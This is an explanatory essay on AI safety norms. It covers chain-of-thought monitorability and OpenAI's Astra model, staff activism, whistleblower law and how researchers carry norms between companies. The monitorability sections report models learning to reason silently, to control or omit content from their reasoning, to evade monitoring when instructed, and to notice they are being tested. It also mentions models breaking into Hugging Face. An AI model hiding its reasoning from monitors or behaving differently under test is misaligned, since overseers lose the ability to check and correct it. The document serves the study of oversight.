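The July 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues proposed this kind of precaution for the whole industry. Its roughly forty authors included staff of the leading developers as well as researchers from Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. The paper asked developers to measure, report and weigh monitorability, and also called for standard tests and disclosure of methods and limitations, as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes.

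The authors set no minimum level of monitorability. A developer could measure the problem, disclose it and take it into account, as the authors asked, and still release a model that nobody could monitor.

The threats were already clear in 2025. In his talk, Korbak listed four:

- A model's reasoning could drift away from readable English.
- Developers could train directly on the reasoning text and teach the model to make it look good.
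- Training on other things, such as the final answer, could have the same effect indirectly.
- New architectures could let models reason in internal numbers instead of words, which researchers call latent reasoning.

For several months the norm seemed to be doing fairly well. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models' reasoning was generally easy to understand and monitor, and that models were still poor at controlling it. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets from their tests so that other developers could use them (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026).

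OpenAI and Anthropic still wanted to follow the rule against training on the reasoning, but they did not always manage to. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that were harder to measure. Anthropic reported a similar accident.

### What OpenAI confirmed about Astra

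OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. On tests developed by Guan and colleagues, monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, but it remained in a few tests because Astra gave a plausible explanation for its answer that left out what had influenced it.

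Astra could also solve much harder problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning. AISI estimated that, working this way, Astra succeeded half the time on competition mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would exaggerate the difference.

The model had also become better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI tested this by giving models instructions about their reasoning text, such as to use only lowercase letters. On reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can follow such harmless instructions may also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Astra's control grew during reinforcement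 learning in a way that previous models' had not, and OpenAI was still investigating why.

When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. But the company found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. In tests where the model needed to write out its reasoning to succeed, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always caught it. OpenAI concluded that the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. This limit is real, but more kinds of misbehaviour will need no written reasoning as models become able to do more without it.

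OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its other tests showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. An outside test in the same system card weakens that argument. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Because of this and its short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence either way. Researchers know about this awareness only because the model wrote it down. If models write down less of their reasoning, developers will find it harder to tell whether good behaviour in a test is evidence of good behaviour outside it.

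### The reports of recurrent depth

The day before the system card came out, OpenAI defended the model after the news site The Information reported that a new technique improved the model's performance but might make its thinking less transparent. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) covers the dispute. The reported technique is called recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is called a looped transformer.

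A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. If the 100-layer model in the earlier example ran all its layers four times, it could do 400 steps between tokens and finish the 5,000-step problem in 13 passes instead of 50. A monitor would then have much less to read, and with enough loops a model might hardly need to write at all.

TNW quoted Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as saying that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", which he called extremely concerning. Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Both men had helped write the 2025 paper. Pachocki added that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the example, that would mean no more than 200 steps between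 tokens.

| Claim about Astra | Where it comes from | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Its reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's | OpenAI | Confirmed |
| It writes out its reasoning less often | OpenAI and outside researchers | Confirmed, but not intentional |
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information | Not confirmed in the system card's discussion of monitorability, which mentions only "any architectural changes" |
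| A new technique may have made its thinking less transparent | The Information | Disputed |
| Training put direct pressure on the reasoning text | A possible explanation for the decline | "Fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure |

OpenAI's denial about architecture is narrower in the system card than in some of the coverage. The company said it was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain the rise in Astra's *control* over its reasoning. It did not say the same there about Astra's ability to reason silently, which recurrent depth would be expected to improve. Korbak, then still at OpenAI, went further on X and attributed the whole drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture. Outsiders could not check either statement.

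If a particular architecture caused the decline, companies could agree not to use it. But if Korbak was right that models become less monitorable as they improve, even when every developer follows the norm, the problem is harder to fix.

Pachocki's worry about a race makes sense in either case. In the two-company game with a penalty, each company kept the norm only if it thought its rival was likely enough to keep it too. A report that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning, whether true or false, could therefore lead other companies to abandon it. A company's assurance that it is still following the norm is worth more if somebody else can verify it.

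### Pachocki's longer answer

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, but said the company could rely on it less and less. He said models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning unsupervised. He also said models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that better pretraining makes them smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

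None of these causes requires anyone to break the norm. The first results from selling agents that work with other people and programs, and a company could avoid it only by giving up much of what customers now pay for.

Pachocki thought the problems could be overcome. He hoped to combine reading the reasoning with monitoring the model's internal activity, but expected AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far monitoring could be trusted. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He called on developers to slow down voluntarily until they had common safety standards, and on governments to coordinate internationally.

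The essay also shows why the chief scientist of a leading company might not be able to act on this alone. Pachocki said OpenAI was focusing its research on self-improving AI because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, although he did not think greatly accelerating AI research was the right collective choice. About a day after the essay appeared, OpenAI announced it was rolling out Astra to selected customers, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

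### Evidence that the decline will continue

OpenAI's next study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), looked at where the loss comes from. It used two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the chain of thought it writes. Korbak contributed to the study but left OpenAI before it came out in November.

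Better pretraining increased how much models could reason silently, without writing. The researchers measured pretraining quality by perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token, with lower being better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some architectural changes also improved silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

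The researchers called the proxies imperfect, and a model that can reason silently or control its text may not use those abilities to misbehave. Even so, they concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. This finding deserves some weight because it is awkward for OpenAI, which relies on the method. It also complicates the company's account of Astra, because if some architectural changes improve silent reasoning, outsiders have more reason to ask which ones Astra used.

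The link with perplexity is particularly bad for the norm because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. The pseudonymous researcher draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asked every frontier laboratory to publish its own figures, as OpenAI had done. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether some developers are losing monitorability faster than their pretraining progress would explain.

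AISI found a similar trend across the models it tests before release. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) had drawn on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might degrade. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the December results from Taylor and colleagues, reports that without written working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. It still considered monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

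### Attempts to save the norm

Redwood Research responded to the Astra dispute within days by asking companies to disclose more. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have them report "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest sequence of steps a model can take without writing anything readable. In the simplified example above, this depth is 100 for the ordinary model and 400 for the looped one. A company could report its model's depth as a multiple of a known open-weight model's, without revealing its design.

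An outside evaluator would verify the figure by interviewing staff, who could also report false statements to it in confidence. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, as long as they were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. A company can drop a prototype much more cheaply than a finished product. Redwood also wants companies to:

- share evidence about monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts run their own experiments;
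- publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability when they design architectures;
- disclose roughly how much of their research effort goes into designs that allow more hidden reasoning.

Measuring depth alone would miss much of the problem. According to Pachocki, Astra's depth was at most twice GPT-4's, yet AISI estimated Astra's silent mathematical ability at almost nine times Sol's. Redwood therefore suggests comparing gains in silent ability with gains in overall ability, which would reveal a technique that disproportionately improves hidden reasoning. But if both abilities rise together, this comparison will look normal while monitoring gets steadily weaker, and only the direct experiments would show the decline.

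The proposal also covers only disclosure, whereas some OpenAI staff wanted companies to agree on limits. Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparedness work on self-improving AI, argued that shared bounds on monitorability were in everyone's interest. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had been talking to outside organisations about possible concrete standards, according to Axios. Limits depend on disclosure because a company that agrees to one needs to know that its rivals are keeping to it, and it can't inspect their architectures itself.

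Other researchers have tried to repair the method. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, which is one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is 1 bit if the reasoning always reveals the answer, about 0.53 bits if it lets readers predict the answer correctly 90 percent of the time, and 0 if it is irrelevant to the answer.

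Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it or taught the model to fool a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method uses no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to produce reasoning just to satisfy one. No one has yet shown that the method works on a model like Astra, and reasoning can predict a model's answer without showing what led the model to give it.

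This method also conflicts with the simplest version of the norm, which is not to train on the reasoning text. Korbak and colleagues foresaw this difficulty in 2025. If the new method proves reliable, developers would do better to judge training by its effect on monitorability than to ban all training on the text.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, questioned the norm more fundamentally. He argued that the chain of thought was always too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety, and that companies should not coordinate around it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that even if a method would eventually fail, that was no reason to break it early while it was useful and had no replacement. Shavit has the better argument for now. Korbak, too, said in September that OpenAI had "no good substitute" for reading the reasoning. But Achiam's point is a good reason to develop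 other methods before this one fails.

### Text, practice and protection

The wording of the norm has become slightly stronger. In 2025 it was only a recommendation from individual researchers. OpenAI has since written that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' alignment carries over to new situations. The promise covers any kind of monitoring, so the company could keep it by replacing chain-of-thought monitoring with a better method.

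OpenAI did most of what the 2025 paper recommended. It tested Astra's monitorability, published unfavourable results at length, and extended monitoring to all of the model's tool use, inside and outside the company. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed the recommendation to weigh monitorability when deciding on a release. The company evidently considered monitorability, and it released the model. There is much less public evidence about how other developers make this decision.

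Outsiders also depend on the company for access to the reasoning. Apollo could see Astra's chain of thought for two of its three days of testing but could not see Sol's. AISI meant to use summaries of the reasoning for monitoring in its cybersecurity tests, but reported that they were missing for up to 80 percent of some long tasks. Reasoning that only the developer can read gives the public little independent protection. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue on grounds of accountability that companies should not gain capabilities at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI.

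The norm has clearly eroded in the protection it provides. Developers still affirm readable reasoning and largely practise it, but it catches less than it used to. Anthropic's pause commitment, by contrast, was removed from the text before anyone had seen it used. The loss of protection is easier to miss than a deleted commitment, and people know about it mainly because OpenAI and AISI kept measuring. OpenAI's promised limit could prevent further erosion, but the system card gives no figure, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a later model has passed it.

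## Can employees hold companies to their safety norms?

A frontier developer can't build models without its employees, and they can see whether it has skipped a test or passed a limit it never published. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people put off leaving and complain first.

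Managers listen more carefully to an employee who could easily leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and few are left to complain. The economist Albert Hirschman saw this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers most likely to complain had switched to them. OpenAI may have had a similar problem in 2024, when Jan Leike and John Schulman, who had each led its alignment research, both moved to Anthropic.

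### Why researchers have bargaining power

AI companies depend on a small number of specialists. The Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for them in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers.

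This power depends partly on how likely managers think employees are to leave, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a project is worth 50 to a company, 20 researchers threaten to leave over it, and losing each one would cost the company 10. If managers think each researcher has a 20 percent chance of leaving, they expect to lose 40 (20 × 0.2 × 10) and go ahead. If they put the chance at 30 percent, they expect to lose 60 and drop the project. But if a sympathetic public statement would lower the chance to 15 percent, the expected loss falls to 30, and the company can issue the statement and keep the project.

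Staff can also use this power against the people who are supposed to oversee a company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had threatened to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman was back within days, and most of those directors left. The board had accused him of not being candid with it and had not cited a dispute over safety. Still, the staff had overruled a board whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors.

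### Google and Project Maven

The best-known staff protest over AI began at Google in 2018. The company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later it published its AI principles, including a promise not to build AI for weapons.

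A year later, Google had let the Maven contract lapse and its pledge was still in place. It had also withdrawn from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. But the principles allowed other kinds of military work, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Google also hadn't given up much money by leaving Maven. The contract was worth at most about $15 million at first, although it could have grown to $250 million a year, according to projections in internal emails.

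Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, nearly seven years after making it. By then the company was selling cloud services to the Pentagon again and had become much less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it fired dozens of employees over sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The employees of 2018 had asked for a policy and got one, but they had no say over later versions of it. The pledge still lasted fairly long for a voluntary promise. Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment lasted less than two and a half years.

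### OpenAI's exit contracts and the right to warn

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements that barred them indefinitely from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, later told a Senate committee that people who signed couldn't tell anyone they had done so (San Francisco Public Press, *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

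OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reports that OpenAI removed them from future contracts and released former employees from them, except where the obligation was mutual. Anthropic also dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements.

In June, Saunders and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to use agreements that prevent criticism about risks, and to create a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

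The demand about contracts was the most successful. A year later the offending terms were gone, though Bullock and Arnold pointed out that OpenAI's promise had left the law unchanged, so another developer could still write similar ones. The demand was easy to meet because the terms were embarrassing, OpenAI gave up little by removing them, and they affected every employee who might leave, including those with no interest in safety. The other demands depended on how managers would treat critics in future disputes, which nobody could check in advance.

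### Pacing the Frontier

A much larger group signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" in late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

An early count, which Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces, used staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the shares are rough:

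| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 10% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | about 3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | about 2% | 199 | 10,200 |

The number of signatories later passed 1,300, including 394 people at OpenAI. Senior staff were far more likely to sign than employees overall. Senior signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

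The companies' support made the petition newsworthy but also makes it hard to describe as pressure on management. Both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some senior Meta researchers signed, but Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Schulman, by then at another AI company, signed but said he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

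Mowshowitz defends the petition's mild wording as necessary to get so many signatures. People could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the petition badly understated the risk. Both may be right. A petition that asks more of companies will probably get fewer signatures, especially from executives.

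The petition is too recent to assess at one year, but it has had some effect on the debate. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked developers to set up an agreed pacing framework immediately. This went further than the petition because it asked the companies themselves to act. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, which broke no promise because the petition had not asked for one.

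### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He also called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

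Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity vested, so he gained nothing from the company's valuation. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem more powerful and to attract rules that favour incumbents. That accusation is harder to make against someone who gave up his shares, although Coxon still had equity in OpenAI.

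Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. In Hirschman's terms, his exit gave them an occasion to use their voice. That they could do this openly reflects well on Anthropic's culture.

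How Anthropic could have responded is less clear. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he expected the pressure to lead there (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). He objected to the race as a whole, and Anthropic could address that only by leaving the race or persuading others to slow down. The company did not respond to the Associated Press's request for comment on the resignation, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. David Sacks called for Anthropic's share offering to wait until someone had investigated the claims, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. The stated reason for Anthropic's six-week delay to a model in November was the risk of unauthorised hacking, not concern about the race.

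### Changes in OpenAI's politics

The clearest reported effects of staff pressure in 2026 concern OpenAI's political activity. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. The company also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent auditing. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. San Francisco Public Press reported that a year earlier, OpenAI had lobbied New York's governor to align the state's RAISE Act with California's less demanding law.

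OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson told Axios that the company has a lot of internal debate, but that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drives its policy positions. The two accounts are hard to separate, since managers and researchers were looking at the same models and incidents. Sources close to the companies offered a third explanation, which is that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to influence its contents.

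The cancelled donation is the best evidence for the researchers' account, because they had criticised that particular group and an advance in AI capabilities is not an obvious reason to cancel a political donation. But public hostility to AI could be a reason, and Brockman may have had both that and the researchers' criticism in mind.

Curi also describes staff influence at Anthropic, where researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

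### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were lead authors on the 2025 paper that proposed the norm of readable reasoning, and both had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager who had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition popularised.

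OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but gave no details. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company denied on 9 October that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

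The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the break-in, and says the company told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for such investigations while this one was under way, and he tried to follow them as they stood.

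Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed, and discussed the work with executives and board members. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive email by accident, and says she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking the story about Astra's architecture, and say the story undermined their work on limits between companies.

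Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers have given far more detail, but they have an obvious interest in being believed, and an employer may have legal reasons to say little about people it has dismissed. OpenAI also needs to be able to punish careless handling of information, since its secrets include ways around its own safeguards. The answer may differ between the three cases, because Wang's concerns an inbox, while the other two concern how far a safety researcher may go in working with outsiders.

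The effect on remaining staff depends less on who is right than on whether the rules were clear. If Korbak broke a clear rule, his former colleagues can avoid doing the same, but if the rules were unclear, as the letter says, a cautious employee will tell outside evaluators less than the evaluators need to know. The letter therefore asks OpenAI to state how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's September promise of ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators. OpenAI could state the rules quickly and without conceding anything about the dismissals.

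### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws bar employers from punishing people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. They often don't cover AI safety concerns because much of the conduct that worries safety researchers is legal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that a new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to get around, then misrepresents the results in public. It is unclear whether this breaks the law, so in 2025, when Bullock and Arnold wrote, an employee who reported it in confidence might have had no protection.

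California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap:

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Violations of law |
| SB 53 | All employees of a frontier developer | Violations of SB 53 |
| SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a catastrophic risk where nobody has broken the law |
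| New York's existing law | Employees | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |

San Francisco Public Press strongly criticizes SB 53 because late amendments removed protections for contractors, advisers and board members, and because the law doesn't mention companies taking back equity, which OpenAI had threatened to do. The newspaper also says that employees generally get protection only after harm has happened, or if they correctly predict a catastrophe that harms more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This second criticism seems too pessimistic. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that every employee can report a violation of the law, and the statute's text on FindLaw requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a danger exists, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected.

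Employees can help hold a company to its safety norms by reporting violations, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An employee who finds that the company has skipped a test its framework promises can report this as a breach of the law. But this only works for commitments that are still in the framework. Anthropic removed its pause commitment, for instance, so employees can no longer report a decision not to pause as a breach. SB 53 also lets employees sue over retaliation and requires quarterly reports to directors on concerns that staff have raised internally, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

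The law protects covered employees only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, on social media, or to an outside evaluator such as METR. It therefore wouldn't cover Coxon's post, the right-to-warn letter, or most of the public criticism that seems to have influenced OpenAI.

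A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who tell officials or their company about substantial and specific dangers, and would stop employers from using contracts to remove that protection. It would not cover disclosures to the press. Senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and 22 groups later signed a letter supporting it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It had not left committee by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

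### Pressure that lasts

The results of staff pressure seem to last longest when a company can't easily reverse them. Once OpenAI had released its former employees from their agreements, it couldn't make them sign again. Google's weapons pledge depended on managers' continued support for years after the protest, when many of the letter's signers had left and the company had new reasons to want military work.

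A specific demand also makes it harder for a company to satisfy its staff with words alone, because employees can check whether a contract has ended or a donation has gone ahead. It is harder to check whether a company supports the eventual creation of tools for pacing AI, and executives can sincerely support it while training the next model. The petition may still prove valuable if governments build those tools, but so far the companies have given up very little because of it.

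Norms can survive the departure of the people who promoted them if others have adopted them. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, whose 2019 paper had proposed model cards, after she protested the firing of her colleague Timnit Gebru. Google said Mitchell had broken its rules on confidential information, and OpenAI made a similar accusation in 2026. Other developers had already adopted model cards, and Google still publishes them. The monitorability commitments Balesni was working on are in a weaker position because companies had not yet agreed to them when he lost his job.

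### Are the researchers accountable to anyone?

Even if staff can enforce a norm, it is debatable whether they should. The early signers of the July petition made up about 4 percent of the workforce at three companies. Nobody elected them, many own shares in their employers, and a few dozen senior researchers can have more influence on a company's policies than most legislators do. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Axios that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, while other policymakers were frustrated by AI companies' changing positions on regulation. At Google, employees were trying to stop work for an elected government. Employees can also defeat a check on their own company, as OpenAI staff did when they brought back Altman in 2023.

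But executives are not accountable to the public either, and they have a stronger duty to shareholders. Some of the researchers agree with the objection. Jason Wolfe, who signed the July petition while at OpenAI, argued that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes, and that those processes can't work unless the public and policymakers know what is happening inside the companies.

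His argument suggests treating some kinds of employee activism differently from others. Researchers who threaten to quit unless their company changes its position on a bill are using the fact that they are hard to replace to settle a political question. They may be right about the bill, but the public has no way to overrule them. An employee who tells California's attorney general that a company has skipped a promised test leaves the decision to an official voters can remove.

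## Do safety norms travel with researchers who change jobs?

Researchers who move to another AI company bring what they learned at the last one. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. Anyone can download Anthropic's safety framework and copy its thresholds, but learning to run a biology trial, or to tell which ambiguous results are worrying, takes practice. Researchers also bring habits, so someone used to having a colleague check a training run before it starts may ask for the same check in a new job. And they stay in touch with former colleagues, so people at rival companies can compare what their employers really do.

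### What studies of inventors found

Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, used tacit knowledge to explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, Boston's technology district. Massachusetts enforced non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining or starting a rival for some time after they leave. California has refused to enforce them since the 1870s. Early Silicon Valley employers sued people who left, and accepted job-hopping only when the lawsuits failed. Gilson argues that employers wouldn't have chosen this arrangement, because each company gains by hiring its rivals' engineers while keeping its own.

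Gilson cites Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut's finding that patent-holding semiconductor engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs within the region eight times as often as those around Route 128. Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so researchers can use citations to trace roughly who learned from whom. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) reports that Almeida and Kogut found patents tended to cite more local work where engineers moved more within a state. This is only a correlation, and Boston and California differed in many other ways. For instance, the boom in personal computers favoured California.

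Michigan provided a better test by accident. A 1905 law had made non-competes void there, and in March 1985 the legislature repealed it as part of an antitrust reform. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis don't mention non-competes as a motive, and two lawyers who worked in the state at the time said nobody had been thinking about them. A draft of *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) followed 98,468 inventors who, before the repeal, had patented in Michigan or in ten other states that didn't enforce non-competes. It counted a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer, and compared the trend in job changes in Michigan with that in the other states.

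Outside the car industry, Michigan inventors became 19.8 percent less likely to change jobs, relative to inventors in the other states. The drop was larger for those with skills specific to their employer or to a narrow technical field. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) reached the same conclusions in the published version.

Newer studies use many changes in state noncompete law instead of one. Reinmuth and Rockall found that a typical tightening cut the share of inventors changing employers by 31 percent after five years. Firms then cited their own earlier patents more and other firms' patents less, which is consistent with knowledge having moved with people. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, also found fewer job moves, and fewer patents even though companies invested more in research.

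This is good evidence that know-how moves with people, but much weaker evidence that norms do. A company that hires a rival's safety researcher may want their skill at training models on human ratings, which also improves the product, but not their habit of delaying a release after an unclear test. Norms also leave no record like patent citations, though system cards might be the closest equivalent. Someone could check whether a type of test appears in a company's cards soon after it hires people who ran that test elsewhere, and whether the test appears less often at companies that didn't hire them.

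The economist Evan Starr reviews surveys in which workers cited a non-compete as a reason for refusing a rival's offer about as often in states that don't enforce these agreements as in states that do. California doesn't enforce them, but in one survey 29 percent of firms there used them for all their workers. People became more open to joining a competitor when researchers told them their agreements were unenforceable, but some still held back because they feared a lawsuit or felt it would be wrong to break their word. So people can follow a rule that no court will enforce, and safety norms depend on the same willingness.

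### Anthropic's founders

The clearest AI case is the group that left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several of them had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, so they had seen the staged release of GPT-2 from the inside. In 2022 Anthropic held back an early version of its Claude model. It released Claude only in March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The delay looks a lot like what OpenAI had done with GPT-2.

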